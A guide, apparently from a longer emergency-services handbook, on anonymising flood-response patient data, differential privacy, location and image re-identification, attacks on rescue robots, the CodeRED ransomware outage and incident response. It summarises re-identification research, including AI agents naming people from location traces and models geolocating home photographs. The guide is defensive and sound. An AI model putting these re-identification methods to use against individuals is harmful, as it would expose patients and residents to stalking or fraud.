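The county first replaces ages with "under 70" or "70 or over", streets with the name of the village, and injuries with "arm or leg". That gives three men and two women under 70, and two women and one man aged 70 or over. Five people are still in groups that are too small, so the county removes sex as well.

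| Age | Place | Injury | People | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | The village | Arm or leg | 5 | Asthma, epilepsy, diabetes, none, none |
| 70 or over | The village | Arm or leg | 3 | Dementia, dementia, dementia |

The table now passes, but planners can't see which street had the most injuries, or that the village needs plaster for five fractures and stitches for three cuts. Nobody could use it to study falls among older women. Eight records can form at most two groups of three or more, so a small village always loses a lot of detail. If the county anonymised all 300 patients' records together, it could keep narrower age bands.

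The table also still leaks health information. Anyone who knows that their 81-year-old neighbour was one of these patients can learn from it that she has dementia, without knowing which record is hers. *Statistical Disclosure Control*, a 2019 guidance note from the UN-run Centre for Humanitarian Data, calls this "attribute disclosure". A fraudster could use the table to look for confused householders after a flood.

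Moving the age boundary to 50 puts the man with diabetes in the older group, so a reader could be only 75 per cent sure about the neighbour. But someone who already knows that the man has diabetes can rule him out and be certain about the neighbour. A stricter rule, l-diversity, requires several different conditions in every group. Three of the four oldest patients have the same condition, so the county should leave out the conditions column or give the conditions only for the county as a whole.

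#### How humanitarian surveys fare

Aid organisations share surveys of people in crises through the Centre's online platform, the Humanitarian Data Exchange. The rules already ban names and other direct identifiers, but when staff assessed 59 datasets, they judged 38 too risky to publish. The contributors of 14 agreed to let staff remove or alter details, which lowered the risk to an acceptable level in all 14. Only five of these went public, and the organisations withdrew the other nine or shared them privately. The 59 aren't a random sample of surveys, but they show that a dataset can be too risky to publish even without direct identifiers.

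The risk of identifying someone in such a dataset can be anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Improving the Management of Sensitive Data on HDX*. It gives the example of a 24-year-old widow in a particular camp, whose age, marital status and location are a risky combination.

The Centre used to accept an average re-identification risk of 5 per cent and later lowered its limit to 3. Pouye and Sahlu, who describe the platform's procedure, write that staff also check individual scores, since a low average can hide one person who is easy to find. A group of three gives an intruder a one-in-three chance of picking the right record. Group size alone brings that chance below 3 per cent only when every group has at least 34 people. Smaller groups can be enough for a survey, because an intruder can't be sure that the target took part, but the county's triage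 file contains everyone the medics treated.

Someone who understands what the data is for should choose which details to give up. For surveys of child malnutrition, the UN refugee agency removed the dates of birth and of the survey but kept each child's age in months, because nutritionists need it.

### Adding noise to counts

Tables of counts can reveal private information about a person, even though they seem safer than records. Suppose the county publishes the number of patients with dementia each day, and it rises from 14 on Monday to 15 on Tuesday. If only one patient arrived in between, anyone who saw her arrive can work out that she has dementia.

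Large sets of tables have the same weakness, because each table rules out some of the possible records behind it. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) showed that the published census tables could be used to reconstruct accurate records of individual people.

Differential privacy limits how much a published number can reveal about any one person. It compares the chance of publishing a given result when a patient is in the data with the chance when she isn't:

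chance with her ≤ e^ε × chance without her

Smaller values of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. At ε = 1, the chance of getting any given result with the patient in the count is at most 2.7 times the chance without them, and vice versa. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the patient was in the count can become at most 73 per cent sure either way after seeing the result.

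To achieve this, the county adds a random number to the count before publishing it. GovTech Singapore's *Applying Differential Privacy* gives the calculation for noise from the Laplace distribution, which produces small numbers often and large ones rarely:

published count = true count + noise
noise scale = sensitivity / ε

Sensitivity is the most that one person's data can change the result. One patient changes a count by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the noise scale is also 1. The noise lies between −3 and +3 about 95 per cent of the time.

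If 200 people at the evacuation centres need insulin, the published figure will almost always be between 197 and 203, and a planner would order the same supplies for any number in that range. If the true count is 2, the published figure could be anything from −1 to 5, so the planner can't tell whether anyone needs insulin. This follows from the privacy guarantee, because readers who could reliably tell a count of 2 from a count of 1 could also tell whether the second patient was there. Noise is therefore suitable for public figures, but the person delivering the insulin needs a login that gives access to the exact count.

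#### Why daily reports use up the protection

Privacy losses from separate reports about the same person add up, as explained in the standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014). Suppose the same two insulin users stay at a shelter for 30 days, and the county publishes their count every day with fresh noise at ε = 1. The total privacy loss is ε = 30, which guarantees practically no privacy. Averaging the 30 published counts will usually give a figure within half a person of the true count.

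To keep the total at 1, the county would have to give each report one-thirtieth of it. NIST describes the same split for 30 related counts, where it makes the noise 30 times larger. A true count of 200 could then appear as anything from 110 to 290. NIST notes that more sophisticated methods can give more accurate results by fitting the noise to the set of questions.

Publishing less often is simpler. Four weekly reports at ε = 0.25 each keep the noise within about 12 either way, so a true count of 200 would be published as roughly 188 to 212. The county can also count only new patients, so that each person appears in one day's figure and the privacy losses don't build up.

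Companies sell software that does these calculations, and some may promise that it makes re-identification impossible. NIST gives this as an example of a claim that buyers need help judging, and its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) explains how to judge such claims. A county should ask the seller what the value of ε is, and whether it covers one report or everything the county will ever publish about a patient.

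### The WHO's daily form for medical teams

The World Health Organization (WHO) developed the Minimum Data Set in 2017 as a standard way for emergency medical teams to report counts without names. *Implementation of the World Health Organization Minimum Dataset for Emergency Medical Teams* describes paperwork with two parts. The first is a medical record of the patient's identity and treatment, which a doctor signs. The second is a tick-box section that records age, sex, health problem, procedure and outcome, but not the patient's identity. A daily report gives the totals of the ticks.

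Teams first used the Minimum Data Set in a large international response after Cyclone Idai hit Mozambique in 2019. According to *First Activation of the WHO Emergency Medical Team Minimum Data Set* (Kubo, Chimed-Ochir and colleagues, 2022), 13 teams sent 282 daily reports covering 18,468 consultations. The form has 85 items, of which 50 are statistics. Teams emailed a file or, where they had no internet, delivered the report by hand.

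The totals were good enough to act on. The share of health problems unrelated to the cyclone rose from 68.7 to 94.5 per cent over the response, and as early as 19 April the coordinators suggested that the foreign teams prepare to leave. Counts also have drawbacks. Teams recorded 133 deliveries but only 94 live births, and the researchers could not work out why. More than half of the health problems were recorded as "other".

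The reports are less anonymous than they look, because an average report covered only about 65 consultations and gave the team's location. Across the whole response, the teams reported 25 deaths, 94 live births and 80 vulnerable children, so most reports must have had a 0 or a 1 in those boxes. A 1 beside a named camp and date could point to a single family. The form also has free-text sections, where a medic might describe someone in enough detail to identify them.

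Differential privacy would not work well for the daily form. If one patient can add a tick to each of five boxes, the sensitivity of the whole form is 5, and at ε = 1 the noise in each box could reach 15 either way. That would obscure the true count in almost every box of a report of 65 consultations, though it would barely affect the busiest week's total of 4,270.

The health ministry should get exact figures through a restricted channel, and the public should get weekly district totals. Leaving out small numbers works only if readers can't recover them by subtraction. If a table shows a total of 18 patients, 12 with injuries and 5 with infections, readers can work out that the blank third row is 1.

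Researchers may hold raw data as well as the totals. *Exploring the Gender and Age Demographics of Patients*, for example, used raw data that the reporting tools produce alongside the daily forms. Rows that list an age, sex, diagnosis and date need the same checks as the eight village records.

### Location traces

Triage records show where the medic found the patient, which shelter the patient went to, and when he reached hospital. Researchers have studied such sequences of places and times mostly with phone data, and they find that very few points are enough to tell people apart.

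Farzanehfar and colleagues used three months of phone records for a million people, accurate to about a square kilometre and an hour. Four random points from a person's trace matched nobody else's in 98 per cent of cases. A 2013 study had found 95 per cent among 1.5 million people. Critics argued that the risk would vanish in larger datasets, and one estimated that only about 1 per cent of people would be unique among some 20 million. When Farzanehfar and colleagues tried his method on their own data, it predicted that about 30 per cent of people would be unique, but the true figure was about 70 per cent. With their own model, they estimate 93 per cent for 60 million people.

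Location data can still reveal where and when it was collected after place names and dates are removed. A Japanese dataset of 100,000 people's movements gave positions on an unlabelled grid and numbered the days. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, matched the crowded squares to public population maps and found that the city was Nagoya. They then matched the quiet days to Japanese public holidays, which gave a start date of 15 September 2019. The quietest day in residential areas was the day Typhoon Hagibis struck. A flood would leave a similar pattern in movement data, which could reveal the date.

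Once the map was restored, two points were enough to single out about 97 per cent of people, and home and workplace together singled out about 68 per cent. Nagoya was still recognisable after added noise blurred each position by around a kilometre. Stronger noise hid more but distorted the population figures that make such data useful.

A person's record can be unique in a dataset without revealing their name, and working out the name used to be much harder. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018) describes an early attempt that correctly named 9 of 172 drivers, and a later comparison in which the best existing methods re-identified only about 20 per cent of people.

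AI agents have made it cheaper to identify people from location data. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone positions around their real homes and workplaces. Using only public sources, the agents correctly named 18 volunteers. That was 42 per cent of the total, and 72 per cent of the 25 the researchers judged could be named at all. Each attempt took an average of 17 minutes and cost $2.24. The agents also named one wrong person, who in a real case might receive an unwanted visit meant for someone else.

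The sample is small, each trace was run only once, and real phone data can be messier. Switzerland also has a detailed public register of buildings that other countries may lack. But "reasonably likely" in the European test depends partly on cost and effort, and a few dollars a person is very little. The county should treat any file with individual patients' places and times as personal data, even without names. It can give researchers who study waiting times the number of minutes instead of the clock times, and the type of place instead of the address.

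### Photographs and video

Blurring is the standard way to hide a face, but a light blur spreads the detail around without destroying it. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, tried to reverse the blurring on pictures of number plates. Software read 35 per cent of the characters through a light blur and 88 per cent after the reversal. Coarse pixelation, which replaces each block of the picture with its average colour, protected the plates better. The software read about 25 per cent of the characters at best, both before and after attempted reversal, close to the 22 per cent it read when the whole plate was one flat colour.

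The attack assumed that the attacker knew exactly which blurring software and settings had been used. For ethical reasons the researchers tested it on plates and digits, so the figures don't carry over directly to faces. An older paper, *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), trained software on faces blurred with YouTube's own tool. The software picked the right person out of 40 more than half the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing.

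A black box over a face removes everything beneath it and leaves the picture nearly as useful to researchers. In the 2025 study, an image-recognition model trained on pictures with blacked-out faces scored 75.1 per cent, against 75.9 per cent with the faces left in. In a video, the box has to cover the face in every frame. A 30-second clip at 30 frames a second has 900 frames, so a face detector that misses the face in 1 per cent of them leaves nine clear pictures of the patient.

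Covering a person's face may not hide who they are. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) tested software that matches the same person across different cameras, and found that blurring faces made the matching only slightly worse. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that such systems can also use clothing, belongings and the way someone walks, so the county should cover the whole body. Medical scans can also reveal identity. In *The ethical adoption of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Mudgal and Das (2019) warn that software can rebuild a recognisable face from a scan of the head.

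Drone photographs and stitched maps can reveal where someone lives, because the files usually carry coordinates. Deleting the coordinates removes the easiest clue, but the picture itself may be enough to locate a house. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on 500 photographs taken in California, many around private homes. Given three guesses per photograph, GPT-5 placed 22 per cent of them within about 560 metres of the true location. On average, the reasoning models were about twice as likely as untrained people to get that close.

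How well AI models can locate a picture depends heavily on the type of picture. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models and found 61 per cent accuracy on images like those people post on social media, but poor results on ordinary street views. Models have improved since both studies. The county's pictures are also much easier to locate, because anyone looking at them already knows which valley flooded and can compare roofs with a satellite map.

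A photograph of a family on their roof can't be made anonymous while it still shows the roof. The county should choose pictures with no people in distress for public release. Researchers training a damage model can have close crops of roofs with the coordinates removed. If they need the coordinates to compare damage with water depth, they should get the pictures under a contract that bans publication and any attempt to identify residents.

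### Training a model without pooling records

Several ambulance services might want a shared AI model that predicts which patients will get worse, without sending one another their records. Federated learning, on which NIST has published a series of articles, lets them do this in rounds:

1. A central server sends every service the same starting model.
2. Each service trains its copy on its own patients.
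3. The services send back the changes to the model's internal numbers, and the records stay where they are.
4. The server averages the changes, giving more weight to services with more patients, and sends out the new model.

If three services have 300, 900 and 1,800 patients, their changes count for 10, 30 and 60 per cent.

The model changes sent to the server can still reveal patients' data. A very simple model might predict risk as *a* × age + *b* × pulse + *c*. Training on one patient changes *c* by some amount, *a* by that amount times her age, and *b* by that amount times her pulse. If the server receives changes of 0.1 for *c*, 8.1 for *a* and 11 for *b*, dividing by 0.1 gives an age of 81 and a pulse of 110. Training on many patients at once blends their data, which makes this harder, but larger models have far more numbers that can retain details.

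A trained model can also reveal patient data. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on, so someone who already has a patient's details can sometimes work out whether she was in the training data. If every patient in that data had overdosed, anyone who learns she was included also learns that she overdosed.

The services can reduce these risks by training on many patients before sending anything, and by using a cryptographic method that reveals to the server only the sum of everyone's changes. Adding noise to the changes, as in differential privacy, also protects the finished model but makes it somewhat less accurate. These measures don't prevent data poisoning, which is harder to catch when nobody can inspect anyone else's records.

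With only 300 patients, the hypothetical county would add little to a shared model, and joining one would take a good deal of work. A simpler option is for researchers to send the county a program that answers their question. A technician reads the program and runs it on the county's own computer, and a second person checks the resulting table for small counts before the county releases it.

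## Noticing an attack and carrying on without the system

Some attacks will get past the county's passwords, keys and encryption, or hit a supplier whose security the county can't control. Crews then have to notice that something is wrong, make the equipment safe and keep working without it. Attacks are hard to notice because a robot under attack can behave much like one with a flat battery or a wheel stuck in mud.

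### A rescue robot under attack

Vuong, Filippoupolitis and colleagues (2014), in *Physical Indicators of Cyber Attacks Against a Rescue Robot*, measured how an attack changes a robot's movement. Their robot had four wheels, a webcam, an on-board computer and a small Arduino circuit board that drove the motors. They used a denial-of-service attack, which floods a computer with so much traffic that it struggles to do its normal work. The attack raised traffic into the robot from about 590 bytes a second to 7.9 million.

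In one test, the robot was commanded to move at a constant speed. Under attack, it stopped four times, each for a different length of time. In another, it was commanded to move slowly for six seconds, fast for six and slowly for six. It stopped six times, took 2.5 seconds to speed up when commanded, and kept moving for 7 seconds longer than it should have.

The researchers then compared these physical signs with Snort, a program that raises an alert when the number of suspicious messages exceeds a limit the user sets. The robot halted during ten seconds of light attack, but Snort raised an alert only when the attack grew heavier. The wheels gave the earlier warning, though a lower limit might have made Snort react sooner.

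The team tested the robot on a stand, connected by cable and powered from the mains, because floor friction, radio strength and battery charge had each affected its movement or might have. A rescue robot in a flood faces all three at once, so although the experiments are good evidence that an attack can make a robot halt, they can't show how often a halt is caused by an attack. The team also tested only one robot and one type of attack, and gave no false-alarm rate.

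### Newer detectors and their false alarms

Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, tested a small wheeled robot that drove an oval route over Wi-Fi, taking 50 speed commands a second. When the attacker cut the Wi-Fi connection, the robot veered off its route. One type of flood attack made it turn wide and steer late, and another made it stop mid-route. No more than 1.6 per cent of messages were lost during the floods, so a connection that looks nearly healthy on a network monitor can still be too poor to drive a robot.

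In the last attack, a computer between the controller and the robot replaced genuine speed commands with false ones. Message delays and losses looked normal throughout. To detect this, the researchers made the controller vary the gaps between its commands at random, following a bell curve. The robot collected 250 gaps, about five seconds' worth, and calculated a number called kurtosis, which shows how common extreme gaps are:

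K = average of (gap − mean gap)⁴ / [average of (gap − mean gap)²]²

A bell curve gives a K of about 3. The attacker's computer has to receive, change and resend every command, which adds irregular delays, so the robot raised an alarm when K fell below 2 or rose above 4.5. It detected all 20 runs with false commands and raised one false alarm in 20 clean runs. If each run was a single five-second window, that rate would produce about 18 false alarms in half an hour of driving. Twenty runs of each kind are too few to give a reliable detection or false alarm rate.

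The random gaps may also be a problem for legged robots, because with the published settings about one command in 160 would arrive more than 50 milliseconds late, enough to make a robot miss a stair. The attack worked because the robot accepted unsigned commands, so message signing is the better protection wherever a robot supports it.

*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (Tan, Minn and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines 44 rules about normal flight with five statistical models that vote on whether a reading looks abnormal. In simulated flights, it caught an average of 93.84 per cent of abnormal readings across six kinds of fault, but only 68 per cent when a motor had lost some of its power. Of twenty students who tried to work out what was wrong with a drone, eighteen succeeded when the system showed them which rule the drone had broken, and three succeeded with only the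 raw data. A county should therefore prefer an alarm that shows why it went off.

| Detector | Tested on | What it caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing check by Gonzales and colleagues | One wheeled robot | 20 of 20 runs with false commands | 1 of 20 clean runs |
| Flight monitor by Tan and colleagues | Simulated drone | 93.84% of abnormal readings | 2.33% of normal readings |
| RIDPS, in the survey by Sabouri | Traffic from robots using ROS 2 | 97.1% accuracy overall | 1.8% |
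| *ViSTR-GP* (2025), which compares camera pictures with a robot's reported movements | Robot arm replaying old readings | More alarms during attacks than three rival methods | Set at about 0.5% |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. The false-alarm rate is also partly a choice. *ViSTR-GP* fixed its rate in advance, and any detector can be set to raise fewer false alarms if its owner accepts more missed attacks.

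A low percentage can still mean frequent interruptions. If the flight monitor checks a drone every two seconds, it makes 900 checks in half an hour, and a false alarm rate of 2.33 per cent produces 21 false alarms. Tan and colleagues found that the false alarms were mostly isolated readings, so they suggest alerting the pilot only after several abnormal readings in a row. If the errors were independent, requiring three in a row would cut false alarms to about one in every 90 flights. But a gust of wind lasts longer than one reading, so the real rate would be higher.

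Attacks are also rare, which makes each alarm less likely to be real. Suppose attackers target one flight in 200, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the rest (invented figures). In 10,000 flights it would give about 48 true alarms and 199 false ones, so a pilot who treated every alarm as proof of an attack would be wrong about four times out of five.

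### Why attacks, faults and rough ground look alike

Most detectors look for abnormal behaviour, whatever its cause. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), a collection of drone flight data, lists hardware, software and the surroundings as sources of abnormal behaviour, and any of them can make a drone misjudge its position. Tan and colleagues count strong wind as an abnormality that their system should catch, but an alert about wind is a false alarm for a crew trying to identify attacks.

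Attacks on legged robots are harder still to detect, because the robots' message traffic rises and falls with each stride and changes again when they climb or carry a load. Sabouri found no dataset of such traffic for training detectors, and none of the detectors in the survey had been tested on a legged robot. A detector on the county's robot dog will probably have a higher false alarm rate than those published.

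Crews can often narrow down the cause with a simple comparison:

| Sign | Attack | Fault | Surroundings | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot halts or steers late | Traffic flood | Low battery, worn motor | Mud, rubble, weak signal | Is another device on the same network slow too? |
| Video freezes | Jamming | Overheated radio | Thick walls, crowded Wi-Fi | Does it recover when the operator moves closer? |
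| Drone drifts on the map | False satellite signals | Faulty compass | Reflections off buildings | Does the landmark check agree? |
| Patient records disappear | Stolen login, ransomware | Full memory | No connection | Does the record open on another tablet? |

The crew should make the robot safe before checking for an attack. One check is rarely enough to identify the cause, since a slow second device could mean a flood attack or an overloaded satellite link.

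### What a robot should do by itself

A robot switches to its fallback behavior when it loses its communication link or flags its sensor readings as unreliable, often before anyone knows why. Each common fallback can also cause harm.

| Fallback | When it is safe | When it makes things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A ground robot on a level floor, away from people's way out | On stairs, in a narrow escape route, or in rising water |
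| Hover | A short loss of the link, with a sound position and enough battery | A drone without a reliable position drifts, and the battery runs down |
| Land | Over open, dry ground that somebody can see | Over water, a crowd or a road, or near an attacker who wants the drone |
| Return home | The link has failed but the satellite position is sound | The position is false, the home point has flooded, or the return height is below a mast |
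| Continue | A short, checked route, with only the link missing | Somebody has changed the route, or people have moved into the way |

Stopping isn't always the safest choice. A wheeled robot can stand still, while a legged one may have a foot in the air. Sabouri warns that an emergency stop on a staircase can freeze the motors at the wrong moment and make a fall more likely. Switching to a backup link can take about two seconds, but the survey recommends under 0.2 seconds for legged robots. One control method kept a four-legged robot stable with delays of up to half a second by damping its movements, but the test took place in controlled conditions without an attacker.

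Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) showed in *SpecGuard* why preventing a crash isn't enough. They sent false satellite signals to a drone that used an earlier recovery method, and it stayed in the air but left its permitted area. In a second test, an attack on its rotation sensor made it drop to 15 metres, below its permitted minimum of 25. During a flood, a drone flying that low could hit a power line.

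Their own system learns in simulation to recover without breaking such limits. It recovered from 92 per cent of attacks, and from more than 90 per cent on real vehicles. The tests covered attacks on one sensor at a time and left out attacks on the software or the control link, so buyers are more likely to rely on ordinary fallback settings for now.

The county sets its drones to return home when the link fails, at a height above every mast on the route, and moves the home point whenever the crew moves. If the pilot suspects the drone's reported position is wrong, she cancels the return and flies by landmarks. If the robot dog loses its link on level ground, it should finish its step and sit down. On stairs, it should keep walking to the next landing, if the maker offers that setting. Without that setting, the crew shouldn't send the dog upstairs over a weak link.

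A technician should test each fallback before the season by switching off the controller in an empty field or a closed room. The robot that Gonzales and colleagues tested left its route as soon as its link failed, and a manufacturer's brochure is unlikely to mention this.

### CodeRED: losing a warning system

A supplier's failure can stop a service across the country. CodeRED, run by the security company Crisis24 through its subsidiary OnSolve, let local governments warn residents by phone, text and email about floods, fires and missing people. On 10 November 2025, attackers encrypted CodeRED's servers. Local governments in 15 states published notices about the attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System*.

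Customers learned little at first. Weld County, Colorado, heard on 11 November that the company had taken the system down because of concerns from its IT department, according to the county's *CodeRED Alert System offline; no impacts to 9-1-1* (2025). Three days later, the company still hadn't returned the county's calls. An emergency manager in Washington state recalled that OnSolve took about a week to tell her it was a cyberattack, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Spokane County, governments across the country hamstrung by cyberattack*.

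A ransomware gang called INC Ransom took credit. Its account differs from the company's in several places.

| Question | What the gang claimed | What the company said |
|---|---|---|
| When did the attackers get in? | 1 November | As early as 31 October |
| When did they encrypt the servers? | 10 November | 10 November |
| Did they copy data? | Yes, and it put the data up for sale | In November, yes. In December, investigators had found no evidence confirming it |
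| Which passwords did they get? | Readable ones, shown in screenshots | Old ones deactivated in 2015, and encrypted ones |
| What about a ransom? | It asked for $950,000, then $450,000, and refused $100,000 and $150,000 | No figures in its customer letter or December findings |

*CodeRED Emergency Alerts Disrupted Across US After Ransomware Breach* (Constantinescu, 2025) reports that the ransom figures come from chat logs the gang published. Gangs publish such logs to pressure victims, so the figures are plausible but unconfirmed.

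The company's own account of the breach changed. In Pinton's *Announcement from CodeRED by Crisis24*, a letter to customers, the company said that someone had removed data from its systems, possibly including names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords. It later confirmed that data possibly linked to CodeRED had appeared online, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Attack Disrupts Local Emergency Alert System Across US*. But in its findings of 22 December, published by the Municipality of Mt. Lebanon (2025), the company said investigators had found a copying tool on one server but no proof that anyone had used it to take data. It said the exposed data contained usernames, phone numbers and old or encrypted passwords, but no names or addresses.

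These accounts are partly consistent. Screenshots of readable passwords could show the ones that the company deactivated in 2015, and a username may be an email address. But the December findings don't explain how the data reached the internet if nobody copied it, and a lack of evidence on a damaged server is weak reassurance. An undated notice from Sonoma County warned residents that the passwords they used for CodeRED might be compromised. Changing a reused password takes a few minutes, so it was worth doing whichever account is correct.

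#### A backup 224 days old

Crisis24 abandoned the damaged platform and moved customers to a new one it had already been preparing. It said it had completed a security audit and hired outside experts to test the new system. The City of Cambridge (2025) told residents that the new platform had imported their contact details but removed every password, so nobody could log in with a stolen one.

The attack damaged the old CodeRED platform so badly that the latest usable backup dated from 31 March, 224 days before the encryption. Anyone who had signed up after that date disappeared from the warning list. The emergency agency in Glynn County, Georgia, didn't know how many residents this affected, according to News4JAX's *Glynn County notifies public after systemwide CodeRED cybersecurity incident* (2025). If 20 residents had signed up each week (an invented figure), 640 would have been dropped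 over those 32 weeks, and they would probably have gone on believing that a warning would reach them. A county can guard against this by exporting its contact list every month and keeping the copy offline.

#### How communities warned people meanwhile

Many agencies also lost a second warning route. They used CodeRED to reach the federal Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which sends messages to phones, television and radio. The City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025) told Texas residents on 13 November that IPAWS was disconnecting agencies that used CodeRED. IPAWS was still working, and disconnecting the agencies made sense because an attacker with access to CodeRED might have sent false warnings. But agencies that had counted on IPAWS as their backup found that their access to it depended on the same supplier.

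Local agencies that lost their alert systems found other ways to warn people. In Nebraska, Stanton County EMA's *Local Wireless Emergency Alerts Are Unavailable* (2025) listed sirens, local media, sheriff's officers and fire crews as alternatives. In Minnesota, Muller's *CodeRED Decommissioned* (2025) told people in Beltrami County that the state could send phone alerts at the county's request, but more slowly. South Carolina's emergency agency could still send federal alerts through a FEMA support line. Constantinescu reports that some places used door-to-door visits.

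Weld County was among the best prepared. It already had an agreement with a neighbouring county's alert authority to send warnings on its behalf, so staff only had to confirm it. Spokane County's staff had to phone the state alert centre, but they said the public could still get every message.

Los Alamos County, New Mexico, had a general communications outage on 11 November, the day after the encryption, and relied on other methods. It wouldn't have used CodeRED anyway, because residents had already raised the problem of receiving phone and email messages during such an outage, according to Los Alamos County's *CodeRED system limited due to security event*. A flood can also knock out phones, so the invented county needs at least one warning route that doesn't use them, such as sirens or loudspeakers on fire engines.

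St. Mary's County, Maryland, approved a supplier for a replacement system on 6 January 2026, eight weeks after the attack, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *UPDATE St. Mary's County CodeRED Emergency Notification System Incident Update* (2026). A county should expect to rely on its backup routes for months after an attack.

### Switching to paper and radio

The same problem can affect dispatch and river data. In November 2026, Vermont dispatchers used backup procedures after a possible cyber incident took a system called Valcour offline, though 911 calls still worked, according to DysruptionHub's *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (2026). In December 2025, ransomware hit the Romanian authority that oversees the country's dams and water monitoring, according to SANS, a security training organisation. A flood team should therefore know how to read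 its river gauges by eye.

The county's plan has five steps, each with a named person and a deputy:

1. **Order the stop.** Anyone can stop a robot that endangers someone. The technician can disconnect a tablet, a laptop or a robot. Only the medical lead can shut down the field server, because every medic depends on it. If nobody can reach her within five minutes, the technician decides.
2. **Isolate the device.** The crew lands or parks a robot first, then disconnects it. A suspect computer comes off every network but stays switched on, since its working memory may show what the attacker did. If files are changing and nobody can disconnect it, the technician switches it off.
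3. **Move to paper and voice radio.** Medics use printed triage tags with the same wristband numbers as the tablets. On the radio they give the number and category, and leave out the name, because strangers may be listening.
4. **Save the logs.** The technician copies drone logs, server logs and access records to a separate disk, and writes down times and actions on paper. Staff photograph any ransom note and don't reply to it.
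5. **Call for help.** A printed list holds the numbers of the supplier, the police, the state alert centre and an outside security firm.

Logs are safer if the county copies them elsewhere before an attack. In Nevada, an attacker cleared the logs and deleted the backups before encrypting state systems, according to The Record. The county should send its servers' logs to a computer that accepts new entries but doesn't allow deletions, and it should keep at least one backup disk unplugged.

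Staff have to type up paper records after an outage. In an invented example, the tablets are down for three hours while 20 patients arrive each hour. Typing up the 60 records takes three hours at three minutes each, and a second person needs another hour to check them, so two people sharing the work can finish in two hours. They should enter allergies and medicines first, and keep the paper until the hospital has confirmed its copy.

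#### When equipment can go back into use

The attackers were inside CodeRED for about ten days before they encrypted anything. A backup from the last of those days might have contained the attackers' software as well as recent data. The county should therefore restore only data from its backups and reinstall programs from the maker's original copies.

A system goes back into use when the technician has found and closed the attacker's way in and replaced every password and key the system held. If she can't find the way in, the system should still return to use, but stay on its own network under closer watch, because waiting for certainty could leave medics on paper for weeks. Staff then compare 30 restored records with the paper tags. If one record in ten were wrong, this check would miss the problem about 4 per cent of the time. The medical lead signs the decision, and medics keep paper tags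 within reach for another shift.

A robot needs the same new keys, plus a supervised test of its movement and fallback behavior. A drone also has to pass the landmark check. If nobody can explain why it behaved abnormally, it shouldn't fly over people.

### Telling patients and authorities

Under the GDPR, an organisation has 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to report it to its data protection authority, even if the crew is still responding to the disaster. It need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk, but it must tell patients without undue delay if the risk to them is high. A breach includes losing access to data, so ransomware can count even if nobody copies a record. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches, so a European service should check which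 rule applies.

In the United States, HIPAA requires the organisations it covers to tell patients about a breach without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering it. If the breach affects 500 people or more, they must tell the federal health department within the same period, and they must also tell the media if more than 500 of those people live in one state. They can report a smaller breach to the department up to 60 days after the end of the calendar year. State laws may set shorter deadlines.

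In the flood example, a theft of all 300 records would fall below the 500 threshold, but every patient would still need a letter. HIPAA doesn't require notice for properly encrypted records if the key is safe. This exemption would probably cover a locked tablet that has removed its master key, but not the unlocked one.

The county shouldn't wait until it knows everything before warning people. The GDPR lets organisations send details in stages, and CodeRED's customers got a broad warning in November and a narrower one in December. That order did less harm than the reverse would have. A first letter should say what happened, which data may be involved, what the patient can do and who will answer the phone. The county should phone someone hiding from a violent partner rather than write, because a letter about a shelter record can reveal where she was.

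### A two-hour exercise

A written plan may fail the first time anyone uses it. After a break-in at a US federal agency, CISA found that the agency's outdated, untested response plans had delayed outside help, according to Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach*.

The invented county can run this exercise in a meeting room and the car park before the season. The exercise needs the commander, a pilot, the robot dog's driver, two medics, the data manager, the technician and the privacy officer. An organiser reads out events from cards. Both drones stay on the ground, and the team uses spare tablets with made-up patient records.

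| Minutes | Event | What the team does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The organiser explains the rules | Each person names who can stop each system | No wrong answers |
| 10–30 | The robot dog halts four times in a corridor | The driver makes it safe and runs the quick checks | Safe within a minute, and two checks before anyone names a cause |
| 30–60 | A ransom note appears on the field server, and six patients arrive | The team isolates the server and moves to paper and radio | First tag within five minutes, all six categories correct at the command post |
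| 60–75 | The alert supplier stops answering, and the river will reach one street in 90 minutes | The commander warns residents by two other routes | A test message reaches the state alert centre |
| 75–90 | A drone loses its link over the river | The pilot describes what it will do and where it will come down | Her answer matches the drone's settings |
| 90–105 | The technician offers a restored server | The team compares ten records with the paper tags | Someone finds the wrong allergy the organiser planted, and nobody signs until the passwords are new |
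| 105–120 | Review | The privacy officer gives the notification deadlines, and the team lists what went wrong | Each repair has a name and a date |

The robot dog's halts should have an ordinary cause, such as a low battery. If the cause on every card is an attack, the team will learn to suspect one whenever something goes wrong, and in the field it may abandon a working robot while someone is waiting to be rescued. The organiser should change the cause each year and keep it secret.

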